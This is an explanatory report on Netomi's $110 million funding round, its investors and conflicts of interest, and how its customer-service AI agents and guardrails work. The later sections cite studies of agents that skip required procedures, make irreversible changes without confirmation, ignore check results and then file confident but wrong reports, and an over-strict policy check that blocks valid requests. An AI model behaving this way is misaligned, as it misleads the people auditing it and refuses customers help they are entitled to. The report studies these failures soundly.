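# Netomi's $110 million funding round and its plan for proactive AI customer support

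## The April 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Netomi is a California software company that automates customer service for large businesses, including airlines, insurers and media companies. On 30 April 2026, it announced a $110 million funding round led by Accenture Ventures, the investment unit of the consulting firm Accenture. Puneet Mehta, Netomi's founder and chief executive, told Reuters that week that the company hopes to solve problems before customers get in touch.

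Customer service departments work through tickets, the records a company opens when customers ask for help by chat, email or telephone. Netomi's product handles part of this work using language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that can interpret a message in ordinary words and write a reply. Mehta told Reuters that the models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out steps it chooses in other systems as well as writing replies, so it can change a passenger's flight rather than only explain how to do it. Sacra's *Netomi*, a profile of the company for investors, describes an agent helping a passenger whose airline has cancelled a flight. The agent finds the booking, checks the fare rules and the passenger's loyalty status, offers other flights and completes the rebooking, including the seat, without an employee's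 involvement. Mehta's example of a short but awkward request, from the chat in United Airlines' mobile app, was "Can I sit with my dog in the exit row", which involves the rules on both pets and exit rows.

Netomi's announcement listed Delta Air Lines, United Airlines, the insurer MetLife, Paramount, the betting company DraftKings, the National Basketball Association and the technology distributor Ingram Micro as customers. The list gives little indication of how much each customer uses the software. United uses it for the chat in its app, and Paramount for chat and voice support at its streaming service, Paramount+. Michael Nuñez's VentureBeat article *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI* (2026) adds the handbag company Coach, which used Netomi in a flagship shop to help customers find their way around. Sacra adds MGM Resorts, where the software handles personnel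 questions for more than 63,000 employees. For Delta, MetLife, the NBA and Ingram Micro, Netomi referred only in general terms to chat, email and voice.

### Who put in the money

Reuters called the deal a Series C round. Startups usually raise money in stages, starting with a small seed round, when there may be little more than a prototype, followed by Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. The company and its investors negotiate a new valuation in each round. By Series C, a company normally has paying customers and wants money to expand. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and usually invests the most, and the other investors join on those terms.

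Six investors joined Accenture Ventures:

- Adobe Ventures, which belongs to the software company Adobe
- WndrCo, an investment firm that the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg co-founded
- SLW, short for Silver Lake Waterman, which finances technology companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange
- NAVER Ventures, which belongs to the South Korean internet company NAVER
- Metis Strategy, a consultancy that advises chief information officers
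- Fin Capital, a venture capital firm

Accenture Ventures, Adobe Ventures and NAVER Ventures are corporate venture arms, which buy stakes in young companies on behalf of an operating business. Ordinary venture funds mostly invest money from outsiders such as pension funds and endowments and answer to them for the return, while a corporate arm answers to its parent, which may want the startup's product as much as a profit on the shares. Accenture and Adobe both announced partnerships with Netomi alongside their investments.

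WndrCo and Fin Capital had also invested in Netomi's previous round, in 2021. The other five are not on the investor lists for any earlier round, so most of the named investors were new, though they did not necessarily provide most of the money.

Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks and now WndrCo's managing partner, joined Netomi's board of directors as part of the deal. A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and votes on large decisions such as a sale. Lead investors often ask for a seat, but this one went to WndrCo, which had led the previous round. Neither Netomi nor Accenture (2026) announced a seat for Accenture.

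Mehta told Reuters that the money would go into customer deployments and research and development. Deployment means fitting the software to one customer by connecting it to the booking or billing system, loading the company's policies, setting rules for when a human takes over, and testing it before launch. This takes skilled labour, and Netomi, with about 170 employees, is small for the size of its customers. Roughly two months after the round, the jobs site TrueUp counted 36 open positions at the company, including 14 in engineering and 22 in India. The openings fit the stated purpose, but Netomi has not published how much of the money will go to each use.

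### Shares or loans

Netomi may have raised the full $110 million by selling shares, but SLW's involvement makes that uncertain.

Silver Lake, a private equity firm, set up the Waterman fund in 2012. Primack (2012) reported in *Is Silver Lake doing venture debt?* that the fund looked like a vehicle for lending. Its regulatory filing listed Rick Stubblefield, a longtime specialist in venture debt, as an executive. Venture debt means loans to startups that already have venture investors. Waterman has since broadened. The deals database MergerLinks describes it as a provider of "flexible financing solutions" and says it became independent of Silver Lake in 2024. According to PipeSeed's investor directory entry, *Silver Lake Waterman*, the firm often uses convertible notes or preferred equity. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later, typically at the next funding round or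 a sale. Preferred equity is shares whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders do.

So SLW may have bought shares in Netomi, lent it money, or done something in between. Netomi's announcement uses the word "funding" throughout and doesn't separate debt from equity. The distinction matters to anyone using the $110 million to gauge investors' confidence. A shareholder loses the whole investment if the company fails and has no limit on gains if it succeeds, while a lender mainly needs the company to survive long enough to repay and has a claim ahead of shareholders if it doesn't. If part of the total were a loan, investors would have bought less than $110 million in shares, and Netomi would owe the rest back with interest. Nothing public shows that any of it was a loan.

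### From msg.ai to Netomi

Mehta started out at IBM's Watson research centre and then built automated trading systems on Wall Street, according to 20VC's *Pre-YC Demo Day* (2016), the page for a March 2016 podcast interview. At the time, Mehta's company was called msg.ai and was going through Y Combinator, a California programme that gives startups a little money and several months of coaching before they present to investors. The company worked on "conversational commerce", or buying and selling through messaging apps. It later renamed itself Netomi, and by November 2021 it described itself as a customer service platform.

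The company is therefore older than the technology it now depends on. Mehta told Nuñez that at the start "the Transformers [paper] did not exist", referring to the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. He said the first version of the product combined different models to get a similar result.

Sources disagree on the founding year. Sacra gives 2015, and Clay's *How Much Did Netomi Raise?* (2025) gives May 2015. SiliconANGLE's *Netomi banks $110M to embed agentic AI deeper into enterprise customer service* (2026) gives 2016, TrueUp gives 2017, and Reuters says "roughly a decade ago". The 2017 date cannot be right, because msg.ai was already near the end of its Y Combinator program in March 2016. For the same reason, 2015 seems likelier than 2016, which may have been counted from the program.

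Netomi's announcement emphasized three early investors: Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division. They invested in an earlier version of the company, so their investments do not amount to an endorsement of the present product. Netomi did not list any of the three among the participants in the 2026 round. It did not say when or in which round they had invested, and the amount is not public.

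The data site GetLatka lists dates for the four earlier rounds and valuations for two of them. The jobs site Employbl lists the same amounts for the Series A and Series B, and the same total of $52 million.

| Date | Round | Raised | Running total | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Seed | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | not given |
| March 2017 | Seed | $4.7 million | $7.3 million | not given |
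| March 2019 | Series A | $14.7 million | $22.0 million | $67.5 million |
| November 2021 | Series B | $30 million | $52.0 million | $210 million |
| April 2026 | Series C | $110 million | $162.0 million | undisclosed |

Index Ventures, a large venture capital firm, took part in the Series A. WndrCo led the Series B, and the existing investors Eldridge and Fin Capital (then called Fin Venture Capital) also took part. Netomi said in its Series B release that it had raised $52 million in total, which matches the sum of the four smaller amounts. The new $110 million brings the total to $162 million, consistent with the "more than $160 million" that Justin Wexler, a partner at WndrCo, gave Reuters.

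Two jobs sites give different totals. TrueUp lists $217 million, which is $55 million more than the known rounds add up to. Simplify lists $147.5 million, which is less than the two latest rounds and the Series A combined. Netomi could have raised money between 2021 and 2026 without announcing it, but a partner at one of its main backers would be unlikely to describe $217 million as "more than $160 million". That figure is the better supported total because it comes from both the company's own count and an investor's statement.

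### Valuation, revenue and profit

Reuters could not determine Netomi's valuation. Netomi did not disclose it to VentureBeat, and its executives declined to give revenue or profit figures. Accenture, the lead investor, withheld the terms of its investment, so its contribution is unknown, as are those of the other six investors.

The valuation would show how much of the company the new investors bought. If all of the $110 million went into new shares, their fraction of the company is $110 million divided by its value after the deal:

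fraction sold = amount invested ÷ valuation after the investment

The size of a funding round is weak evidence of a company's worth. To take two arbitrary valuations, the new shares sold for $110 million would make up 22% of Netomi at $500 million and 11% at $1 billion. The lower valuation would mean that investors saw a mid-sized business in need of a lot of capital, and the higher one that they expected it to grow very large.

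TrueUp lists a valuation of $0.2 billion next to the date of the April 2026 round, but it seems to have carried that figure forward from the 2021 Series B because it had no newer one. The site calculates the value Netomi has "created" by subtracting total funding, which it puts at $217 million, from valuation, and gets minus $7 million. That implies a valuation of $210 million, the same figure GetLatka records for November 2021.

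The evidence on revenue is even weaker. In the 2021 release, Netomi reported revenue growth of 300% for 2020 and said it was on track to "triple revenue again" in 2021. Growth of 300% is a quadrupling, which is inconsistent with "triple again", and without a starting figure neither claim can be converted to dollars. GetLatka lists revenue of $8.3 million in December 2020, $15.6 million in November 2021, $22.6 million a year later and $46.6 million in July 2025. By those figures, revenue less than doubled over most of 2021, well short of tripling.

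Either Netomi missed its target or GetLatka's figures are wrong, and there is good reason to doubt the figures. GetLatka gives no source for the first three, marks those for 2023 and 2024 as its own estimates, and attributes the latest to a user's submission. It also dates the company's founding to 2017, a year after the first seed round in its table. The $46.6 million figure, from nine months before the deal, is at best a rough indication of Netomi's scale.

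When Nuñez asked about the finances, Mehta instead described what customers gain, saying that a typical large deployment has an impact of at least tens of millions of dollars. Netomi's revenue from such a deployment depends on its prices, which it does not publish.

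## Investors that also sell or integrate the product

A strategic investor buys a stake in another company partly to help its own business, as corporate venture arms usually do, while a financial investor wants only a return on the shares. Both usually take a minority stake, which leaves control with the founders and other shareholders. An acquirer buys control, and normally the whole company. Accenture also makes acquisitions. In October 2026, it bought Sagacity, a British customer data firm, and added more than 140 employees to its customer operations business, according to Tech.eu's *Accenture acquires UK customer intelligence firm Sagacity* (2026).

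Customers, resellers and integrators do not need to own any shares. A customer pays to use the software, a reseller sells it to other companies for a margin or commission, and an integrator charges to connect it to a client's other systems. One company can hold several of these roles at once, as three of Netomi's investors do.

| Investor | Kind of investor | Role besides investing |
|---|---|---|
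| Accenture | Strategic | Offers Netomi to its clients and helps them install it |
| Adobe | Strategic | Connects Netomi to its own product for brand websites |
| Metis Strategy | Strategic | Advises chief information officers, who may buy such software |
| WndrCo | Financial | Has a partner on Netomi's board |

Accenture and Netomi announced that Accenture would bring the platform to its clients, but neither said whether Accenture would sell licences itself or earn a commission on them, so calling it a reseller would go too far. Netomi also did not list Accenture or Adobe among its customers in its announcement.

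### The Accenture alliance

Netomi described the partnership as a global alliance to build a "playbook", meaning a standard procedure for deploying AI agents at large companies. Both executives Accenture quoted on the deal work for Accenture Song, its marketing, sales and customer service division, so Song is probably in charge.

The main attraction for Netomi is access to buyers. Accenture's *2025 Irish Statutory Accounts* (2025) reports about 9,000 clients, including three quarters of the Fortune Global 100 and 500. Of its 200 largest clients, 195 have worked with Accenture for at least ten years. Netomi, with about 170 employees, would need a long time to get that many introductions on its own.

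Justin Wexler, the WndrCo partner, told Reuters that the alliance would also provide hundreds of trained Accenture employees to help customers introduce the AI agents. Accenture has not confirmed the number, and its release mentions training only in a quotation from Mehta, without a figure. Hundreds would be a tiny share of the roughly 786,000 people Accenture employed at the time, but even 200 would outnumber Netomi's whole staff. The alliance may therefore let Netomi take on more deployments without hiring at the same rate.

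Accenture makes similar arrangements with much larger partners. It will train up to 1,000 engineers with Google Cloud to install Google's Gemini Enterprise at clients' offices (Stanciuc, *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants*, 2026). In March 2026, Accenture also expected to more than double its work with newer AI and data partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir over the coming year (Bloomberg, *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling*, 2026). Training a few hundred people on Netomi is a real commitment, but clients will also hear about many other AI products from Accenture.

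### Accenture's minority stakes

Accenture said in September 2026 that Accenture Ventures backs companies that extend what Accenture's clients can do with AI. It was explaining the unit's investment in Within, a startup that maps how a company's employees work. As in the Netomi deal, the investment was announced together with a partnership, and the terms were not disclosed.

It is hard to judge from either release how unusual it was for Accenture to lead Netomi's round. Accenture wrote in both that it had "made an investment", and in the Netomi release only WndrCo's Jeffrey Katzenberg, in a quotation, calls it the lead investor.

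Accenture accounts for its minority stakes in one of two ways. Where it has significant influence over a company, which accountants usually presume if it holds at least 20% of the votes, it records its share of that company's profits and losses. It generally keeps other private stakes at cost until they lose value or a new share sale sets a different price. If its stake in Netomi falls into the second group, a later funding round at a higher price would let Accenture record a gain.

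In its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Accenture valued its private stakes without a readily determinable market value at $568.9 million on 31 May 2026, a month after the Netomi deal. That was up from $366.0 million nine months earlier. Including stakes in companies over which Accenture has significant influence, the total was $925.3 million. The note on these investments gives only totals, so it does not show what Accenture paid for its stake in Netomi.

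Accenture supplied only part of the $110 million, so its investment was less than 0.16% of its $68.8 billion in assets. At that quarter's rate, Accenture takes in $110 million of revenue in about 13 hours.

### Adobe and the question of exclusivity

Adobe's Brand Concierge is a conversational assistant that companies can put on their websites to answer visitors' questions about products. On 20 April 2026, ten days before Netomi announced its funding, Adobe (2026) named Netomi among the partners whose AI agents would work with Adobe's own in Brand Concierge. The aim is for one conversation to cover finding a product, buying it and getting help afterwards. For example, a shopper might ask Adobe's agent which router suits a large house and return a week later because the router won't connect. Netomi's agent could take over the support request.

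The Adobe connection gives Netomi a way into websites that Adobe already supplies. In *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI*, Mehta tells VentureBeat that "most important websites" run on Adobe Experience Manager, Adobe's software for building and managing sites. That is a sales claim, although Adobe's position among large brands is strong. Netomi also hopes to use the connection to offer support before a customer asks for it.

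The partnership is not exclusive. Adobe named two other Brand Concierge partners alongside Netomi. Algolia makes search software and mostly does a different job, but [24]7.ai sells AI for customer service and competes with Netomi directly. Adobe is also building its own support features. Its *Current release information* (2026) lists a Support Agent, under April 2026, that helps website visitors troubleshoot problems and complete tasks. From Adobe's description, the agent mainly gives guidance, while Netomi's agents can also change a booking in an airline's system. Adobe could narrow that gap, which would put Netomi in competition with one of its shareholders.

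It is unclear how far the integration has progressed. In March, Adobe opened Brand Concierge to agents from customers and other companies, starting with its own image generator, Firefly. It gave no launch date for the Netomi integration in April, and in August it added a catalogue of skills and integrations. Netomi does not appear in the release notes from February to October 2026, but this is only weak evidence of delay because Adobe may connect partners without announcing each one there.

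Netomi and Accenture also have ties to each other's competitors. Netomi's agents are available in IBM's catalogue for watsonx Orchestrate, its software for coordinating AI agents, according to Netomi's news page, *Resources*. IBM competes with Accenture for consulting work. Accenture Ventures has also backed Cresta, which sells AI for contact centres. A large company that asks Accenture for help with customer service could therefore hear about products from at least two companies in which Accenture has a stake.

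### Metis Strategy and WndrCo

Metis Strategy is a much smaller consultancy than Accenture but has close ties to the people who approve software purchases. Netomi says Metis has advisory relationships with hundreds of chief information officers at Fortune 500 companies and has trained its entire team on the platform. Metis also plans for its consultants to build AI agents for clients. It will therefore advise executives on which technology to adopt while owning part of one supplier whose product it knows particularly well.

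This report counts WndrCo as a financial investor because it has no announced part in selling or installing the software. It has still promoted Netomi considerably. Wexler, who led WndrCo's investment in the 2021 round, demonstrated the product to VentureBeat and gave Reuters the figure for Accenture's trained staff. Katzenberg praised Netomi in both companies' releases and now has a director's duties to it. The two men probably know Netomi better than any of the new investors do, but their firm also benefits if others think well of Netomi.

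### Whether the round validates the product

Netomi wrote in its announcement that the round "validates Netomi as a leading enterprise-grade agentic CX platform", where CX stands for customer experience. The company did not spell out why a funding round would show this. The argument presumably has three premises:

1. The investors know what large companies need.
2. They examined Netomi's product before they invested.
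3. They would not risk their reputations on a weak one.

Accenture has worked inside most of the world's biggest companies for years, and Adobe counts more than 20,000 brands that have built their businesses on its software. From this work, the two investors mainly know what large companies buy and how those companies' systems fit together. That makes Accenture a good judge of whether Netomi can win contracts, but it takes test results to judge whether Netomi's agent gives a passenger the correct refund.

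The investors very likely examined the product, since buyers of a large stake normally check a company's finances, contracts and technology, but none of them has published what it tested or found. John Bolze, who leads AI solutions at Accenture Song, said that the platform stands out because it improves response times and supports human employees. He gave no measurements and did not compare it with any other product.

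In its 2025 annual report, Accenture warns shareholders that it evaluates private companies using information that public-company disclosure rules do not cover, according to Market Inference (2025), a website that summarizes company filings. The warning is standard and does not suggest that Netomi withheld anything, but it does mean that outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation.

WndrCo's decision to invest again is better evidence in one respect, because the firm had watched Netomi for more than four years. But existing investors sometimes put in more money partly to protect their earlier investment, so a second investment can reflect hope as well as good results.

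The claim about reputation is the weakest of the three. Accenture also warns in its annual report that the technologies or products of the private companies it backs may never materialize, according to another Market Inference summary. An investor that makes many small investments expects some to fail, and hardly anyone would think less of Accenture's consulting because a startup it backed closed.

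If Accenture put Netomi's agent into an airline's app and the agent misinformed thousands of passengers, Accenture could damage a client relationship worth far more than its stake in Netomi. The argument that Accenture is risking its reputation on Netomi should therefore become stronger as it completes deployments.

Web and news searches up to early December 2026, seven months after the announcement, found no client that had adopted Netomi through Accenture. There may still be some, because large companies can take many months to choose and approve software, and some do not let suppliers name them. Installation need not be the cause of any delay, since Netomi says it launched at Paramount+ in two weeks. Accenture's announcement of its investment in Within quoted an executive at the software company Blackbaud, who described what Accenture and Within had found in Blackbaud's processes. A satisfied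 client chosen for a press release is only modest evidence, but Accenture's Netomi announcement, by contrast, quoted no client.

The investors also do business with each other, so their backing doesn't amount to independent endorsements of the product. In April, Adobe listed Accenture among nine large integrators building services on Adobe's AI products. In June, Adobe (2026) announced that it and Accenture Song had developed a framework for AI-run customer experiences. Either company's participation may have made Netomi more attractive to the other, even if neither thought Netomi's technology was clearly better than a competitor's.

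The round is good evidence that well-informed companies expect Netomi to find buyers, and having them as partners makes sales more likely. It is much weaker evidence of how well the AI agents work.

### Accenture's interest in its own recommendation

Accenture can earn money from Netomi in two ways, and they affect its advice differently.

The larger sum will probably come from fees. Accenture charges for consulting, which includes setting up new software, and for managed services, in which it runs part of a client's business. Consulting brought in $36.9 billion and managed services $37.3 billion in the fiscal year to August 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*. Accenture could earn similar fees by installing a competitor's product, so fees give it little reason to prefer Netomi. But they do give it a reason to recommend a large AI project over a cheap remedy, such as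 rewriting a confusing refund page so that fewer customers need help.

The shares give Accenture a reason to prefer Netomi. Neither the size of its stake nor its fees are public, but an invented example shows how the two might compare. If Accenture owned 5% of Netomi and a new contract raised Netomi's value by $10 million, its stake would gain $500,000. A $3 million fee for installing the software would be six times as large, and Accenture might have earned most of that fee by installing another supplier's software. The example suggests that the shares bias Accenture's advice only moderately. Its trained staff add to the bias, because Accenture can start a Netomi project sooner than one for which it must first train people.

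Clients of large consultancies are probably used to this kind of conflict. Accenture's ten biggest technology partners accounted for more than 60% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so it regularly recommends products from companies its own income depends on. But an ownership stake is less visible than a well-known partnership, so a client considering Netomi on Accenture's advice has good reason to ask how large the stake is, whether Accenture receives a commission and which other products it compared.

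Accenture's stake in Netomi also gives it a reason to make the deployments work. When a software project fails, the supplier and the integrator often blame each other while the client pays both. An integrator that owns part of the supplier loses on its shares as well as with its client, so it may assign better people and get problems fixed faster.

That is an advantage, but mostly after the client has chosen Netomi. It doesn't assure the client that Netomi was the best choice. It could also do harm if the project went badly, because Accenture would have an extra reason to advise continuing when the client would be better off stopping.

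### How startups with corporate investors have fared

Research on corporate venture capital offers some support for Netomi's choice of investors. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner's *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (2000) compared corporate investors with independent venture firms, using data on more than 30,000 venture investments. One measure of success was whether the startup later went public. Startups with corporate backing did at least as well as the others, particularly when their business overlapped with the investor's. Accenture's business overlaps with Netomi's because both work on customer service for large companies.

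Gompers and Lerner also found that corporate investors tended to pay higher prices than other investors. A strategic investor can accept a high price because it expects to earn money elsewhere, for instance from installation fees. If Netomi's valuation becomes public, a high figure in a round led by Accenture would therefore be weaker evidence of Netomi's expected profits than the same figure from an ordinary venture fund.

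*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, by Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian (2014), compares the patents of venture-backed startups with and without corporate investors. The startups all went public between 1980 and 2004. Those with corporate investors were younger, riskier and less profitable, yet they produced more patents, even when compared with companies that had similar measurable characteristics. The researchers suggested that corporate investors understand the technology better and tolerate failure for longer.

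But corporate investors may have picked more inventive startups, and matching companies on measurable characteristics cannot fully rule that out. Patents are also a poor measure of what Netomi needs from Accenture, which is mostly client introductions and people to install the software.

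## How Netomi's AI agents handle a customer's request

People use the word "chatbot" for several kinds of customer service software, most of which cannot rebook a flight. A scripted chatbot follows a prewritten tree of questions and answers, so it can't help a passenger whose problem isn't in the tree. A search tool finds the right help page and quotes or summarizes it. It can explain the rebooking rules, but it can't access the passenger's booking. An assistant for employees drafts a reply or suggests a next step, which an employee can use or ignore, while an AI agent changes the booking itself.

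According to Sacra, Netomi sells AI agents under the name Autopilot and an employee assistant called Co-Pilot, which works inside programs that support staff already use, such as Salesforce. Netomi's *An agentic AI architecture built for the reality of enterprise complexity* divides the agents into knowledge agents, which search for answers, and action agents, which look up and change records in a client's systems.

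The ability to change records makes an AI agent's mistakes more serious. Cloud Security Alliance's *From Chatbots to Agents* describes earlier chatbots as working "entirely in the realm of text". A passenger can still ask someone else after getting a wrong answer about baggage, but may not get back a seat that the agent gave up by mistake.

### Rebooking after a cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger types "flight cancelled, need to get to Denver tonight" into the airline's app. The message goes to the orchestration layer, which is software that connects the language model to the airline's systems and routes, checks and records each action.

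The agent begins with intent classification, assigning the message to a type of request, in this case "rebook a flight". The type determines which written procedure, or playbook, the agent follows, so a mistake here affects every later step. A passenger who writes "I can't make my flight" may want a later flight or a refund, and an airline that rebooks people for free after a cancellation may charge those who missed their flight.

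Next, the agent must establish who is asking. Passengers using the app have usually signed in already, but on the phone the agent has to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts accessing an account based on a name alone as a violation. The agent then fetches the booking with a tool call, a structured request from the model to another system.

The booking shows the type of fare. The agent looks up the rules for that fare and the passenger's loyalty status, and searches for flights with available seats. Agents often fail to find the right rules. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test on healthcare administration, they opened on average only 29.3% of the policies a task required. A playbook that names the documents to read should reduce this problem.

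The agent then offers the passenger a few flights. A good offer includes the terms as well as the price. *PROBE* (2026) tests agents at a simulated airline with 20 policies, one of which requires the agent to state the fare class and refund terms with every quote. Once the passenger picks a flight, the agent makes the change with another tool call, and the orchestration layer records it.

Netomi's *Your AI team shouldn't need an AI team* demonstrates a similar case at NovAir, a fictional airline. A passenger who has missed a flight asks for options. The software classifies the request with 98% confidence, retrieves a policy on waiving change fees, finds two flights and passes a policy check. The passenger chooses the 7:15 a.m. flight, and the agent books it. The trace shows no step for looking up the passenger's booking, which the agent would need to see whether the waiver applies. Netomi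 may have shortened the example.

The agent may escalate a case, or hand it to a human employee, at any point. Netomi's *The best support interactions are the ones that never reach your team* lists three triggers: a rule set by the client, signs of frustration or distress, and the customer's status, such as VIP. In another NovAir example, a complaint about a crew member goes straight to customer relations. According to Sacra, the employee receives a summary of the conversation, the customer's mood, the key details and the reason for the escalation, so the customer shouldn't have to start again.

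### Which language models do the work

In January 2026, Netomi was using two OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's *Netomi’s lessons for scaling agentic systems into the enterprise* (2026). GPT-4.1 made the tool calls because it responded quickly and predictably, and GPT-5.2 did the harder reasoning needed to plan tasks with several steps.

For the passenger going to Denver, GPT-5.2 might plan to find the booking, confirm the cancellation, search for flights tonight and compare them with the fare rules. GPT-4.1 would turn each step into a tool call with the right booking reference and date. Many requests need little planning, so sending all of them to GPT-5.2, the stronger but slower model, would make customers wait for no benefit. Either model can cause an error on its own, since GPT-4.1 can correctly carry out a flawed plan from GPT-5.2 or enter the wrong date when the plan is good.

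Netomi also gives the models the kind of instructions OpenAI recommends. It reminds GPT-5.2 to stay on task through many steps, and tells GPT-4.1 to get facts such as seat availability from a tool instead of making up an answer. These instructions make errors less likely, but a model can still ignore them.

Netomi has not published which model versions it runs now. Netomi's *An agentic AI platform built for the reality of enterprise complexity* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Cohere as suppliers, along with Netomi's own models, and Sacra adds Meta and Mistral. Clients can also use their own models. Two airlines could therefore run Netomi on different models, and United's chat may no longer use either of the two models OpenAI described. It is unclear which tasks go to Anthropic's and Google's models.

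Using models from several suppliers protects Netomi if one raises its prices or has an outage. Each replacement needs testing, though, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Netomi's software lets clients run the same test conversations on several versions before switching.

### Running steps in parallel

Netomi runs some steps at the same time to shorten the wait. The times below are invented, but they show how much this can save.

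| Step | Takes | Starts, in sequence | Starts, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | 0.4 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Fetch the booking | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Fetch the loyalty status | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Search for other flights | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Write the reply | 0.8 s | 2.7 s | 1.6 s |
| Reply finished | | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |

With parallel lookups, only the slowest one counts:

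total time = 0.4 + max(0.6, 0.5, 1.2) + 0.8 = 2.4 seconds

A faster loyalty lookup would therefore save nothing, while halving the time for the flight search would bring the total down to 1.8 seconds.

The example assumes that the three lookups are independent, which is true if the app already supplies the customer's account, route and date. If the agent has to get the destination from the booking, it can't start the flight search until the booking arrives, and the total rises to 3.0 seconds. In either case, the agent has to find flights before it can offer them in its reply. An agent could start a likely lookup before it finishes classifying the request, and a wrong guess would only waste that lookup.

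Changes to a booking are riskier to run early. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts it as a violation if an agent goes from a lookup to an irreversible change without getting the customer's confirmation when its instructions require it. The order of steps still matters after the customer agrees. When a passenger switches from a flight that is still running, an agent that gives up the old seat while booking the new one will leave the passenger with neither if the booking fails.

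Netomi wrote, when it announced wider availability on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that its software coordinates work across several systems at once "without introducing latency or operational risk". That is plausible when the software only looks up information, but changing several systems at once carries some risk in any software.

### What each control catches and misses

Netomi uses guardrails and other controls on its models. Guardrails are rules, enforced by software, that limit what an agent may say or do. The independent studies below tested similar controls or the errors they should catch, but none tested Netomi.

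Several use the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing a simulated database. The best score on these tasks among the models that the access service OpenRouter runs was 80% on 20 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*.

Netomi's software checks every tool call against the format that the receiving system expects. This catches a missing booking reference or an impossible date, but not a correctly formatted call that takes the wrong action, such as cancelling a ticket when the fare rules forbid it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

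The airline tools in that test are designed to accept forbidden changes, but a real reservation system may reject some of them. Extra checks did not improve results on the test's retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves.

Policy checks compare an action with the company's rules. NovAir, for example, requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500. These checks work well when the answer depends on recorded facts. Reddy and colleagues added four policy checks to GPT-5.2, the model Netomi used for planning in January, and the share of successful runs rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment, but they found a similar gain in an experiment with GPT-4o mini, which they did repeat.

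The check for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a change, but the check for baggage blocked 42 changes, 40 of which were correct and should have been allowed. A badly written rule can therefore turn away customers who are entitled to help.

Netomi lets clients write their rules in plain English. It has not explained whether its software turns them into fixed code or has a language model judge each case. Code gives the same answer every time, so a client can test it before launch. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model converted an airline policy into 16 coded rules, which gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), software also drafted the rules, but people then corrected them, and the rules covered only the part of the policy that a check on a tool call can enforce.

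*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline tasks are procedural, such as getting the passenger's consent or looking something up first. Many of these depend on the conversation, so checking only the tool call can't confirm, for example, that the passenger agreed.

Kang and colleagues had a second language model read the whole conversation before the agent made each change. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78%. All of GPT-5.4's gain came from tasks it was supposed to refuse. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, it got 5 right in all four attempts, with or without the second model. That is a poor sign for rebooking, which also requires the agent to make a change.

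Checks on single actions also miss violations that build up over several steps, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. For example, two $300 refunds to the same passenger would each pass NovAir's $500 rule unless the software added them up.

Masking personal data catches a card number that a customer types into the chat, but it can miss ordinary details about someone other than the customer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an agent may show customers their own name, email address and flights, but not anyone else's. A filter that only recognizes types of data cannot tell these cases apart. It can also mask details the agent needs, such as a booking reference.

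When confidence is low or the data is ambiguous, Netomi's software switches from free-form answers to a fixed procedure. Mehta told OpenAI that when an agent is uncertain, it "knows exactly how to back off safely". The fallback catches vague requests but misses mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested five models on 60 workplace tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request would break a rule because of a fact the model didn't have access to. In one, a folder of welcome documents for a new engineer also held a restricted file about pay. Each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 tasks. Wu and Gong hid the facts on purpose, so the results don't show how often this happens at work. A fallback triggered by uncertainty would probably have helped little, because nothing in the information the models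 had pointed to a problem. An airline's agent could have the same problem if a fraud warning were stored in a system it can't read.

Netomi logs the tool calls, the sources used and the model's reasoning, so people can review them for errors afterwards. It keeps metadata for seven years, according to *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI*. Reviewing logs can reveal errors that a score misses. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found skipped procedures in runs with perfect scores, including 11 cases in which the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator.

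An auditor should trust the record of an agent's tool calls more than the agent's own report. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long company manuals, found that some agents ran a required check, acted against its result, and then wrote reports that were "detailed, well-structured, and wrong". Netomi's claim of "zero broken guardrails" has a similar weakness, because a violation that raises no error isn't counted until someone finds it.

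Netomi's "AI authority matrix" sets out what the agent may do alone and when it must bring in a human. Mehta compares it to autonomous driving. Clients can also require particular functions in their systems, such as issuing a refund, to follow fixed rules. CX Today's *Human-in-the-Loop AI* argues for setting such limits in advance, because an employee who steps in later is often reacting to a mistake the AI has already made.

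The matrix can stop an expensive action even when the agent is confident, which the fallback cannot do. But the matrix does not catch harm from actions the client considered minor. For example, a free rebooking to the wrong city might not need approval because it involves no refund. Even when approval is required, an employee who reads only the agent's summary may approve the agent's mistake.

### When rules conflict and records disagree

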